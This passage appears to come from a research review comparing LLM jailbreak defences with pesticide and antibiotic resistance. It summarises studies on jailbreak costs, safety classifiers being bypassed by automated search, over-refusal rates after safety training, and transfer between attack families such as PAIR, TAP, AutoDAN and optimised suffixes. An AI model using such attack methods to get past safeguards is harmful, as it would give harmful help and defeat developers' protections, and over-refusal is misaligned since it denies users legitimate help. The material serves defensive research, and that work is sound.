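Attackers can also choose a jailbreak that causes almost no loss of accuracy. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated search for a string of text that gets a request past a separate safety classifier. It got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy. Strings that worked better against the classifier didn't reduce accuracy further. Some complex ciphers also got past the classifier more than half the time, but models lost about a third of their accuracy.

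Jailbreaks may still reduce performance substantially on longer tasks. The loss tended to be greater on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test of a model working as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones, but they still advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

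Suppose a loss of accuracy reduced the spread of a jailbreak by the same proportion. If a defence stops 90% of susceptible attacks, a jailbreak with a 7.7% loss would become less common only if the defence were active in fewer than one generation in 29. With a 2% loss, the limit would be about one in 114. The average accuracy loss on the strongest model is therefore too small for rotation to work, even if jailbreaks spread exactly like genes.

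### The price of finding a jailbreak

Jailbreaks also take effort to find, which attack success rates usually don't show. A model jailbroken on the first attempt and one jailbroken on the tenth both count as failures. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the computation used in each attack, including that of the target, any model that helped the attacker and the judge that checked for success.

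They tested three kinds of attack on small open models: ready-made templates, rewording by a second model and optimised suffixes. The table shows how much computation each attack needed to make Tulu 3 give harmful answers to half of 200 requests. Tulu 3 has eight billion parameters, and its developers released a version from each stage of training. The figures are in trillions of arithmetic operations, averaged over the requests, and "not reached" means that ten attempts weren't enough.

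| Version of Tulu 3 | Templates | Rewording | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| After training on example answers | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| After training on preferences between answers | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

All three attacks took more compute after training than on the base model, but template attacks still took little. The same was true of larger models. From the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one, the compute needed rose 20-fold for a suffix attack but only 2.8-fold for a template attack. Most of the 20-fold rise is due to the larger model's size, because every step of the search has to run the model.

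Training against one family can also make another easier to use. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training on attacks in natural language. The extra training raised the effort needed for rewording from 31.3 to 44.8 and for templates from 21.2 to 24.5. Suffixes didn't reach the halfway mark on the original model, but they reached it at 189 on the SafeRL version. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between the natural language in training and the odd strings that a suffix search produces.

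*AI Security Leaderboard* measures the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons. The test used 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random from known techniques. It found 63 that were universal on Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. None were universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so it doesn't show what a more persistent attacker would have to spend on those two models.

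These sums are a real obstacle, but they aren't fitness costs. A resistant insect bears its fitness cost in every generation, whereas an attacker pays for the search once and can then reuse or share a universal jailbreak. A high search cost is more like a low mutation rate, which delays the first appearance of resistance but doesn't make it recede afterwards. Attackers can also sometimes search on a cheaper model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and these succeeded for 15% of requests on Qwen3-8B.

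### What robustness costs the model

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. At first it gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful requests. After training on 1,000 such requests paired with short refusals, it did so for only 0.8%, but its average score on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. That was below the 40.8% scored by the ordinary model it was built from. Training on safety examples with longer reasoning instead left the average score at 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time. The requests were plain ones, so the experiment shows the effect of refusal training in general, not of adversarial fine-tuning specifically.

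How much reasoning ability a model loses in safety training depends heavily on how developers do the training. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the loss came from making a model imitate text unlike its own, so they had the model rephrase the safety examples before training on them. Training on the original refusals cut the average reasoning score of a smaller model, s1.1-7B, from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rephrased ones cut it only to 48.7%. The share of safe responses to jailbreaks was 91.2% with the rephrased refusals, compared with 98.8% with the originals. This resembles compensatory evolution, since most of the reasoning loss disappeared while most of the protection remained.

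Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training step as well. At each step they calculate one gradient for safety, *g*ₛ, and one for reasoning, *g*ᵣ. Each gives the direction of change in the weights for that goal. They then replace the safety gradient with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\; g_r$$

If the two directions are compatible, their product *g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ is zero or positive and the formula leaves the safety update unchanged. If they conflict, the formula removes the part of the safety update that would harm reasoning. The seven-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses to jailbreaks rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. Across models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, average scores in maths, coding and general knowledge changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. The formula seems to explain only part of this, because leaving it out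 lowered a maths score by just 2.5 points.

The main drawback of this training was that the model refused far more harmless test prompts, 47.7% compared with 4.7% before. Adding harmless prompts that look dangerous to the training data reduced this to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate. *AdvChain* (2025), which uses adversarial examples of reasoning, also kept capability losses small. A seven-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points on one maths test and lost 2 on another.

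Over-refusal is harder to avoid because harmful and harmless prompts can look alike. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces the problem to how training on one prompt affects a model's response to similar ones. The model processes harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes in much the same way throughout safety training, so training it to refuse the harmful prompts also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

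Adversarial fine-tuning can make a model refuse many more harmless prompts, because it teaches the model to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on attacks alone reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against an eight-billion-parameter model from 11.5% to 2.1–3.1%. But the refusal rate rose from 20–22% to 74–84% for harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, and from 4.5% to 32–36% for ordinary harmless prompts.

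However, defences that reduce jailbreaks by similar amounts can differ widely in how much over-refusal they cause. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares several defences on Llama 2, a 2023 model that complied with 72% of the harmless prompts in XSTest before any defence was added. Two of the defences each reduced the average attack success rate from 14.2% to below 2%, but the model still complied with 60% of the harmless prompts under one and only 10% under the other.

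Comparisons between finished models suggest the same thing. Across 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (−0.032), though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate one. A model can be overcautious without being safe. Airavata, for example, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

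These costs fall on users and developers rather than attackers, so they can't make jailbreaks less common. A developer whose customers complain about refusals may relax the training. Robustness can also decline when nobody intends it to. As the table for Tulu 3 shows, the two later stages of training halved the computation that templates needed, and the success rate of templates after ten attempts rose from 50% to 90%. This looks like resistance receding after a treatment stops, except that the defender is losing protection.

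### An unused jailbreak doesn't become rarer

When spraying stops, a fitness cost makes resistance rarer because susceptible insects outbreed resistant ones. A saved jailbreak has no such competitors. Its *c* is zero while nobody uses it, so an untreated generation leaves the odds unchanged. During a pause, the stock of working jailbreaks therefore stays the same, or grows if attackers add new ones.

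The jailbreak tax doesn't change this, because attackers can avoid it whenever a plain request works. They can stop using the jailbreak, get the better answer and keep the old prompt in case the defence returns, whereas a resistant insect can't put its gene aside when the spraying stops. The jailbreak is then used less often but remains just as available, and its availability is what matters if even one success is too many.

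Jailbreaks might still decay in other ways. Model updates can break old prompts, and attackers may lose interest, forget their methods or stop maintaining their tools. There is some evidence for the effect of updates. *AI Security Leaderboard* adapted most of its techniques instead of copying published prompts, on the assumption that developers had patched the exact wording of popular prompts but that the underlying methods would still work. The test did not report either assumption as a finding.

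The leaderboard's results for two versions of Grok show that updates can have mixed effects. Grok 4.3 had ten expert-designed universal jailbreaks for biology, and Grok 4.5 had none. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Zhu and colleagues also report that most of their 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifier, although most of the 28 came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards.

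These examples don't support rotation, because developers' own efforts probably explain much of the decay. A patch is a treatment, and a prompt that it blocks may work again if the developer removes it. Rotation works only if jailbreaks decay after the developer stops defending against them. Optimised suffixes are the most likely to do so, since they depend more on the details of a particular model than role-play prompts or ciphers do. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved suffixes from one model to another, the success rate fell from 99% of requests to 15%. But an update to a single model might change much less than a switch to a different model.

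Lost skill would matter most for well-defended models. On Grok 4.5, 385 of the expert's 500 jailbreaks were universal, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones, so experience clearly helps. But a random search that costs $58 per success needs little experience. Estimating the effect of lost skill would require following attackers over time to see how quickly they lose their skills, and none of these studies did that.

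Blumstein and colleagues' advice to make the fitness cost of resistance as high as possible does apply to jailbreaks. A developer could favour defences that leave attackers with only the disguises that degrade the model's answers more, such as complex ciphers. Those attacks wouldn't become rarer over time, but they would produce less useful answers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking shows how difficult this is, because a single method that succeeds often and degrades answers only slightly is enough to defeat the plan.

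## Cross-resistance: does training on one attack family protect against others?

Old jailbreaks don't disappear when people stop using them, so a model has to withstand all of them at once. How much training this takes depends on whether learning to withstand one attack family also protects against others. Farmers and doctors have long studied whether pests and germs that resist one pesticide or drug also resist others, though unlike model developers, they usually hope the answer is no.

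### One mutation, two insecticides

Cross-resistance is resistance to one treatment that also protects against another. Blumstein and colleagues give the example of *kdr*, a gene that protects insects against both DDT and pyrethroids. Both insecticides interfere with the sodium gates of nerve cells, so one genetic change can protect against both. Insects that evolved resistance to DDT may therefore survive pyrethroids they have never been exposed to.

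Collateral sensitivity, the reverse of cross-resistance, means that resistance to one treatment increases vulnerability to another. Kashif, James and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing collateral effects of antibiotic resistance to sustain antibiotic efficacy*, describe an example in bacteria with mutations in the gene *trkH*. The antibiotic tobramycin enters a cell with the help of an energy gradient across its membrane. The mutations weaken this gradient, so less tobramycin gets in. But the cell also uses the gradient to pump out another antibiotic, nalidixic acid, so it removes that drug less well and becomes more vulnerable to it.

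Which of the two effects occurs depends on both the pair of treatments and how the organism became resistant. Blumstein and colleagues report that a mutation in the *para* gene of fruit flies protects them against DDT but makes them hypersensitive to deltamethrin. Deltamethrin is a pyrethroid, so resistance to DDT can make an insect either less or more sensitive to a pyrethroid.

Doctors could use collateral sensitivity if they knew which resistances cause it. Shapiro (2019), in *mSphere of Influence*, singles out two 2013 attempts to map it, one by Lázár and colleagues and one by Imamovic and Sommer. Imamovic and Sommer's map covers the gut bacterium *E. coli* and 23 drugs in clinical use, according to *Laboratory Evolution of Antimicrobial Resistance in Bacteria to Develop Rational Treatment Strategies*. Imamovic and Sommer looked for sets of drugs where resistance to each increases sensitivity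 to the next, and proposed giving them in turn. Gentamicin and cefuroxime were one such pair.

These maps have proved only partly repeatable. Kashif and colleagues review an experiment in which ten strains of *E. coli* evolved resistance to ciprofloxacin. Eight became more sensitive to gentamicin and seven to fosfomycin. Results were less consistent in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, even among populations that started from the same strain. After adapting to cefsulodin, some populations were more sensitive to gentamicin, some were unaffected and some were more resistant, because they had acquired different mutations. *Evolutionary Instability of Collateral Susceptibility Networks in Ciprofloxacin-Resistant Clinical Escherichia coli Strains* notes that the early maps relied almost entirely on laboratory strains. Given this variation, a similar map for language models would probably require repeating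 each measurement several times.

### Why developers want what farmers avoid

Cross-resistance can leave a farmer with only one useful product out of two. It also invalidates the calculation behind mixtures. In Raymond's example of two drugs, only one cell in 10¹⁴ should resist both. If every cell that resists the second drug also resists the first, one in 10⁸ does, a million times as many. Blumstein and colleagues therefore advise choosing treatments that work through different mechanisms, ideally with collateral sensitivity between them.

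A developer, by contrast, is trying to make the model robust. If training on one family protects against five others, the developer can skip five rounds of training and perhaps avoid the over-refusal they would add. The protection might even extend to undiscovered families.

For a model, this effect is usually called transfer. One way to measure it is

$$T_{ij} = 1-\frac{\text{ASR of family } j \text{ after training on family } i}{\text{ASR of family } j \text{ before training}}$$

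A value of 1 means that training on family *i* stopped every attack from family *j*, and 0 means it made no difference. A negative value means the training made those attacks more successful, which is the counterpart of collateral sensitivity. Transfer, like the ASR, means little without a measure of over-refusal.

### Training on attacks that a program discovers

The most direct comparison of two training sets comes from Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*. They trained one language model to attack another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without showing it any known jailbreaks. The attacker rewrote harmful requests in several ways and learned by reinforcement learning, which made rewrites that earned a higher reward more likely. The reward was

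$$R = (1-r)\cdot\frac{s+c}{2}\cdot I$$

where *r* is 1 if the target refuses and 0 otherwise, *s* and *c* rate how specific and convincing its answer is, and *I* rates how well the answer fulfils the original request. Multiplying by *I* stops the attacker from earning a reward by turning a harmful request into a harmless one. The attacker mostly settled on fictional framings.

The researchers then trained the target on about 800 successful rewrites and 800 plain harmful requests. Reinforcement learning alone raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%. In a second stage, they trained it on its best refusals and on helpful answers to harmless prompts.

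They tested the result against five attack families not used in training, with 100 harmful requests from each of two collections. In PAIR, a second model refines a rewording by trial and error, and TAP extends this to a branching search. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates by mutation, PAP uses persuasion, and the last family translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani. They measured harm with a score that is 0 for a refusal and otherwise rises towards 1 as the answer becomes more specific and convincing.

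The training cut the mean harm score by 43.2%. To test whether the choice of attacks mattered, the researchers repeated the procedure with successful PAIR prompts instead of the discovered attacks, which cut the score by only 28.6%. The table shows the harm scores averaged over the two collections.

| Attack family | Before training | Trained on discovered attacks | Trained on PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
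| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The 28.6% figure overstates the transfer from PAIR because it includes PAIR itself. On the other four families, training on PAIR reduced the harm score by only 9%, compared with 51% for training on the discovered attacks. Even TAP, which works much like PAIR, lost 11% of its effect. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tests jailbreak detectors, puts PAIR and TAP in the same group because both use a second model to refine the prompt. So grouping attacks by how attackers produce their prompts may not predict transfer well.

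Markasserithodi and colleagues think their attacker rediscovered basic techniques that many families share. That is plausible, but the experiment only shows that PAIR prompts made a narrower training set than the discovered attacks did. A mixed set of known families might have done as well as the discovered attacks, but they didn't test one.

The model's robustness also had drawbacks. It answered all of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but only 44.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. It complied with 96% of those about the privacy of public figures, but only 8% of those about safe contexts such as games and fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in subjects that need reasoning. The researchers report these drawbacks only for the discovered attacks, so some of the extra transfer may come from a general tendency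 to refuse anything that resembles fiction.

The mean harm score rose only for translation, and the rise came entirely from one of the two collections, where the score went from 0.040 to 0.115 as refusals fell from 92% to 77%. The training procedure is a more likely cause than collateral sensitivity, which would depend on the choice of attacks, because training on PAIR also raised the score on that collection, to 0.124. The researchers suspect that the procedure slightly weakened the model's safety in other languages.

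Two more rounds of attack and training increased the total reduction to 66% and then 76%, although translation stayed above its original level on that collection. The attacker also adapted and got past refusals more often. Its success rate rose from 51% to 76% over the three rounds, but the harm score of the answers it obtained fell from 0.47 to 0.22.

### Broad protection from fifteen examples

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, achieved much broader transfer with a very different method. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the strength of 20% of its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on. They needed only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples, and tested the method on five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

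In one experiment, researchers drew all 15 harmful training examples from a single source, either plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, or optimised suffixes. They tested each version on nine sets of 235 harmful prompts. Undefended models refused 71% of the prompts on average. Models trained on plain requests refused 96.4%, those trained on human-written jailbreaks refused 98.3%, and those trained on optimised suffixes refused 97.2%. Models trained on all three sources refused 96.6%, which is within the range of the single-source results.

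The next table gives the share of prompts refused in four of the nine sets, averaged over the five models.

| Tested on | No defence | Trained on plain requests | Trained on human-written jailbreaks | Trained on suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 90.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57.2% | 94.4% | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| Optimised suffixes | 69.5% | 95.6% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
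| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% | 98.5% | 92.3% |

The models made these gains while still answering 97% to 99% of ordinary harmless prompts, and their refusals on XSTest rose only from 8.6% to between 10% and 12%. However, the overall averages give a lot of weight to optimised-text attacks, which make up six of the nine sets.

The column for plain requests is the most revealing because those examples contain no jailbreak. The models already refused nine in ten such requests, yet a little more training on them improved protection against every kind of disguise. The defence seems to strengthen the model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests instead of teaching it to recognise particular attacks. If so, the best biological comparison is *kdr*, a mutation that protects insects against several insecticides because they all act on the same target.

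### Why the two results differ

Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the base model can't explain the whole difference. Before any defence, the model refused 71% of PAIR prompts in Obidov and colleagues' tests, but only 8% to 11% in Markasserithodi and colleagues' tests. The teams used different requests and judges, but such a large gap suggests that their versions of PAIR also differed greatly in strength.

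Fixed test attacks explain more of it. Obidov and colleagues appear to have made the prompts in their main tests for the undefended models, since those models refused at the same rates in a separate test with adaptive attacks. In the adaptive test, the researchers ran the suffix search and PAIR directly against models defended with plain requests only. Those models refused PAIR attacks 81.5% of the time on average, compared with 93.8% in the main tests, so about three times as many attacks got through.

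The difference was even larger on Llama, where the defended model refused 98.3% of the fixed PAIR prompts but only 78.3% of the adaptive ones. Without the defence, it refused 71.5% of the adaptive prompts, so the defence stopped about 24% of the adaptive PAIR attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Training on discovered attacks also reduced the harm score for PAIR by 24%. The measures differ and the match may be a coincidence, but the results no longer look contradictory.

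Markasserithodi and colleagues' results show how much testing on fixed attacks can overstate how well a defence works. None of the published PAIR prompts they replayed succeeded against their trained model, but when they ran PAIR afresh on requests from the same benchmark, the model refused only 11% of the time.

Some of the transfer survives adaptive attacks. On the other four models, the defence based on plain requests stopped between 55% and 85% of the adaptive PAIR attacks that had succeeded before. The amount of transfer therefore also depends on the base model, much as collateral sensitivity depends on the strain of bacterium.

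The effect of the training method is harder to judge. Obidov and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on 15 harmful examples from the three sources combined. The models refused 96% of attacks but answered only 25% of ordinary harmless prompts, so the apparent transfer came largely from indiscriminate refusal. A fair comparison would apply both teams' methods to the same examples and base models, then rerun every attack on models with similar rates of over-refusal.

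### Similar wording may matter more than similar purpose

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) compares single families more carefully, though not on a chatbot. Its model, Laya, reads a text and picks one of several options, for example to sort customer messages. The attacks are prompt injections and other changes to the text that alter Laya's choice. Khan and P fine-tuned Laya on its usual data plus 761 extra examples, each altered by one family of attack. They gave a control model the same extra examples unaltered, to separate the effect of the attacks from that of more training.

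The table shows how often three kinds of unfamiliar attack succeeded against the control, and by how many percentage points each kind of training raised or lowered that rate.

| Tested on | Control | Trained on injected commands | Trained on leaked answers | Trained on character noise | Trained on irrelevant filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New injected sentences | 34.3% | −30.0 | −29.1 | −4.5 | −15.8 |
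| Unicode tricks | 34.7% | −2.2 | −1.0 | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| New irrelevant filler | 17.0% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +6.2 | −7.7 |

Training on injected commands protected almost as well against leaked answers as training on leaked answers did, and vice versa. Khan and P conclude that the model learned to discount any added sentence that names an option, whatever its wording. But almost none of this protection carried over to invisible or look-alike characters. In one case, training on character noise made the model more vulnerable to irrelevant filler.

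Jailbreaks may follow a similar pattern. According to *MIXAT*, models trained on optimised suffixes remain vulnerable to persuasive rewording. Ehghaghi and colleagues found a possible case of collateral sensitivity, in which a model with extra training on natural-language attacks became easier to break with suffixes. Both cases involve one family that reads like ordinary language and one that doesn't. The results for attention heads fit this pattern less well, since training on suffixes also improved protection against PAIR.

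Average success rates can also understate how much a persistent attacker gains. After Khan and P trained Laya on four families together, a typical unfamiliar string succeeded 5% of the time, but an attacker who could try 34 strings on each text and keep the best one succeeded on 58% of texts.

Detectors often transfer even better, at least on fixed tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the omitted family, with no false alarms. *BASIS* (2026) trained a separate detector on each of six types of prompt injection, and every detector perfectly distinguished all six types from clean text. Training on all six together improved only the accuracy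 of the detector's confidence.

These results are weak evidence about fine-tuning a chatbot. A detector only has to flag that something is wrong, while a chatbot has to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Neither result involved an attacker trying to fool the detector, and the classifier that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested failed against that kind of attacker.

### When training for one threat makes another worse

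The clearest example of negative transfer is in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026). Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt with misleading additions as it would to the same prompt without them. The researchers trained Gemma-3-27B-IT on one threat at a time and tested it on four.

Only the prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, is comparable to a single attack family. Their other threats are broader, and one is jailbreaking as a whole. Sycophancy is the tendency to adopt a user's mistaken suggestion, and frustration means responses that resemble distress after a user has repeatedly rejected the model's work. Lower numbers are better in every column, but the columns use different scales.

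| Trained on | Sycophancy | Jailbreak ASR | Frustration | Prefill attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against frustration nearly eliminated it but raised the jailbreak attack success rate from 0.49 to 0.87. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure. That is the right way to respond to an impatient user, but not to someone seeking harmful help. In their view, training against one threat helps with another when both call for the same correction, and backfires when they call for opposite corrections.

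If that explanation is right, negative transfer should be rarer between jailbreak families, because a model should refuse a harmful request in all of them. The greater risk is from what developers train alongside jailbreaks, such as patience with difficult users. The frustration result also shows that training can reduce robustness even when it includes no jailbreaks.

The row for jailbreaks is odd because the training reduced the other three problems but not jailbreaks themselves. With about 100 test prompts, the change from 0.49 to 0.51 could easily be due to chance. The method probably matters. Another version of consistency training, which matches the model's attention patterns instead of its words, lowered the same model's jailbreak ASR to 0.24, but raised it from 0.06 to 0.27 on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The table combines two methods, one for sycophancy and another for the other two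 threats, so its rows aren't strictly comparable. Gautam and colleagues caution that the table covers only one base model.

### What a full transfer matrix would need

A full matrix would have a row for each family used in training and a column for each family used in testing. None of these studies comes close to that for jailbreaks. The matrix from Obidov and colleagues has three rows, one of them for plain requests, and the one from Markasserithodi and colleagues has two, one of them for a mixture of discovered attacks.

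Every row would have to use the same harmful requests, with only the disguise changing. Otherwise, protection might seem to transfer between families when the model had only learned to refuse certain topics. Released datasets don't always allow such a comparison. *Beyond AUROC* found that all the prompts in one suffix family shared the same underlying request, and rebuilt the family with 850 different requests.

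The matrix would also need two control rows, one for training on the same number of ordinary examples, as Khan and P did, and one for training on plain harmful requests. The second control is essential because the attention-head results suggest that much of the apparent transfer between attack families may come from refusal training in general.

The researchers would have to run each attack from scratch against each trained model, with the same effort for every family. They would also have to measure over-refusal on harmless prompts written in the style of each family, such as role play and translated questions, and repeat the training with different random seeds and base models. Six families and two controls, with three base models and three seeds, would require 72 trained models and 432 sets of attacks. The training could be quick, since the attention-head method took about a minute per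 model on average with 30 examples. Running the attacks would probably take most of the computing time.

Such a matrix could help a developer choose which families to combine. The simplest prediction treats each kind of training as independent, so the shares of attacks that survive multiply. If a developer trains on a set of families *S*, then

$$\text{ASR}_j(S) = \text{ASR}_j(\text{before})\times\prod_{i\in S}(1-T_{ij})$$

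The results of Markasserithodi and colleagues provide an example, using harm scores instead of ASRs. Against PAIR, 76% of the original score remained after training on discovered attacks and 21% after training on PAIR. If the effects multiply, training on both should leave about 16%, a harm score of roughly 0.10. On the other four families combined, 49% remained after training on discovered attacks and 91% after training on PAIR, so training on both should leave about 45%. The mean score over all five families would then be about 0.18, compared with 0.27 after training on discovered attacks alone. A worse result would mean that the two kinds of training overlap or interfere with each other.

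The pattern of the matrix would matter more than any single number. If transfer were high everywhere, training on one family would be enough, and order or combination would hardly affect robustness. If families fell into groups with high transfer within each group and little between groups, a developer could train on one family from each. Transfer may also run in only one direction, as it can between antibiotics. If training on human-written jailbreaks protected against suffixes but not the reverse, the developer could leave out the suffixes. A negative value would mean that training on one family makes another more effective, so a developer who trains on the first should also train on the second.

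High transfer could come from several separate protections or from one general tendency to refuse. If it came from one tendency, an attacker who found a way to suppress it could defeat the protection against every family at once. Such a model would be like a crop with one broad resistance gene instead of a pyramid of several. Researchers could test whether an attack adapted to one family's protection also defeats the protections against other families.

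Like the recurrence for fitness costs, the formula gives the same answer regardless of training order. But order may matter a great deal if later training causes forgetting. Measuring the effect of order would require training on each pair of families in both orders and comparing the results, or 30 ordered pairs for six families.

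## Rotation and sequence: one attack family after another

Farmers and doctors have long debated whether to alternate products on a schedule or use each one until it fails. The case for alternating depends on conditions that jailbreaks mostly don't meet. Order still matters when developers train a model on one attack after another, because the model can forget what it learned from earlier attacks.

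### What rotation has to assume

Besides a fitness cost and a replacement that escapes cross-resistance, rotation needs the resting product to be absent from the environment. Dusfour and colleagues point out that mosquitoes pick up insecticides from farms and homes as well as from public spraying, so a health ministry that stops using a product may not stop the selection for resistance to it. Similarly, when one developer changes its defences, attackers can keep using and refining the same jailbreaks on other companies' models.

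Farmers must also switch while resistance is still rare, so they need to detect it early. The usual test exposes live mosquitoes to a fixed dose of insecticide, and it often misses resistance until the genes for it are common. DNA tests can detect it earlier. After a survey found resistance genes across Brazil, the national dengue programme replaced the pyrethroids it used against adult mosquitoes throughout the country, including where tests on live insects hadn't confirmed resistance. A developer can look for jailbreaks in its own traffic, but it can't count the ones that attackers keep secret.

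### Counting treated generations

Suppose a farmer has two insecticides, A and B, and counts each as failed once half of the insects resist it. If resistance has no fitness cost, resistance to A stays the same in every generation when the farmer doesn't use A. If there is no cross-resistance, using B doesn't change it either. All that matters is how many times the farmer has used A, so A has a fixed budget of treated generations:

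$$n_A = \frac{\ln(O_{\text{fail}}/O_{\text{start}})}{-\ln(1-e)}$$

Here *O* is the odds of resistance to A, taken at the start and at the point of failure, and *e* is the share of susceptible insects that a treatment kills. B can be used for *n*_B generations before it fails. A sequence uses A until it fails and then B, while rotation alternates between them. Both strategies last *n*_A + *n*_B generations.

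The table shows how many generations pass before both products have failed. In this example, each product kills 45% of susceptible insects, and one insect in a thousand resists it at the start.

| Plan | No fitness cost | 10% fitness cost | No fitness cost, and one gene defeats both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A until it fails, then B until it fails | 24 | 33 | 12 |
| The same, but returning to A after B fails | 24 | 36 | 12 |
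| A and B in alternate generations | 24 | 36 | 12 |

With a 10% fitness cost, rotation lasts three generations longer than a sequence that never returns to product A. The advantage disappears if the sequence does return to A, because resistance to A declines while B is in use. The benefit comes from resting a product, which a farmer can do without a fixed schedule. With complete cross-resistance, two products last no longer than one. When Bourguet ranks rotation above sequence, the difference must therefore come from a fitness cost or from something this simple count leaves out.

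The column without a fitness cost applies to jailbreaks, because an unused jailbreak doesn't become rarer. Rotating two defences would give a developer no more protected time than using one and then the other. It might give less, because attackers would see both defences early and could work on ways around each one even when it was out of use.

### Cycling antibiotics in intensive care

*The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance in intensive care units* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that directly compared rotation with a mosaic in eight units in five European countries. Each unit used each strategy for nine months, in random order, with a break in between. This design, a cluster-randomised crossover trial, compares each unit with itself. It assigns whole units instead of individual patients, which makes sense because bacteria spread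 within a unit.

During cycling, each unit changed its preferred first treatment every six weeks, rotating among three groups of antibiotics. During mixing, it changed the preferred treatment from one treated patient to the next. The researchers surveyed the patients in each unit once a month for several kinds of resistant bacteria and found them in 168 of 745 patients (23%) during cycling and 184 of 853 (22%) during mixing. After adjustment, the rate during mixing was 1.04 times the rate during cycling, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.29. This interval is compatible with a modest difference in either direction, but not a large one.

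We would expect a result like this from counting treated generations, because both strategies divided use among the same three groups of drugs. Cross-resistance may also have limited both strategies. All three groups are beta-lactams, the family that includes penicillin, and some bacterial enzymes break down drugs from more than one group. The trial compared the two strategies only with each other, so it doesn't show whether either is better than letting doctors choose.

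*Ecological theory suggests that antimicrobial cycling will not reduce antimicrobial resistance in hospitals* (Bergstrom, Lo and Lipsitch, 2004) modelled bacteria spreading between patients. The outcome depends on how often a strain meets a different drug when it reaches a new patient. During cycling, most patients receive the same drug for weeks, so a strain that resists it can spread easily. During mixing, the next patient may well be taking a different drug. The model therefore predicted that mixing would usually do better than cycling, but the later trial didn't find this advantage.

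### When a new insecticide joins a failed one

Rotation looks even worse when one of the products has already failed. Kezeta-Bondja, Wondji and Djidjou-Demasse (2026), in *Optimizing insecticide deployment strategies to delay quantitative resistance in mosquito populations*, simulated mosquitoes that were already resistant to one insecticide when a second came into use. Resistance in their model varies by degree and reduces fertility, so a fully resistant mosquito lays about 14% fewer eggs than a susceptible one. They compared how much the mosquito population fell under rotation and under a mosaic that divided exposure equally between the two insecticides.

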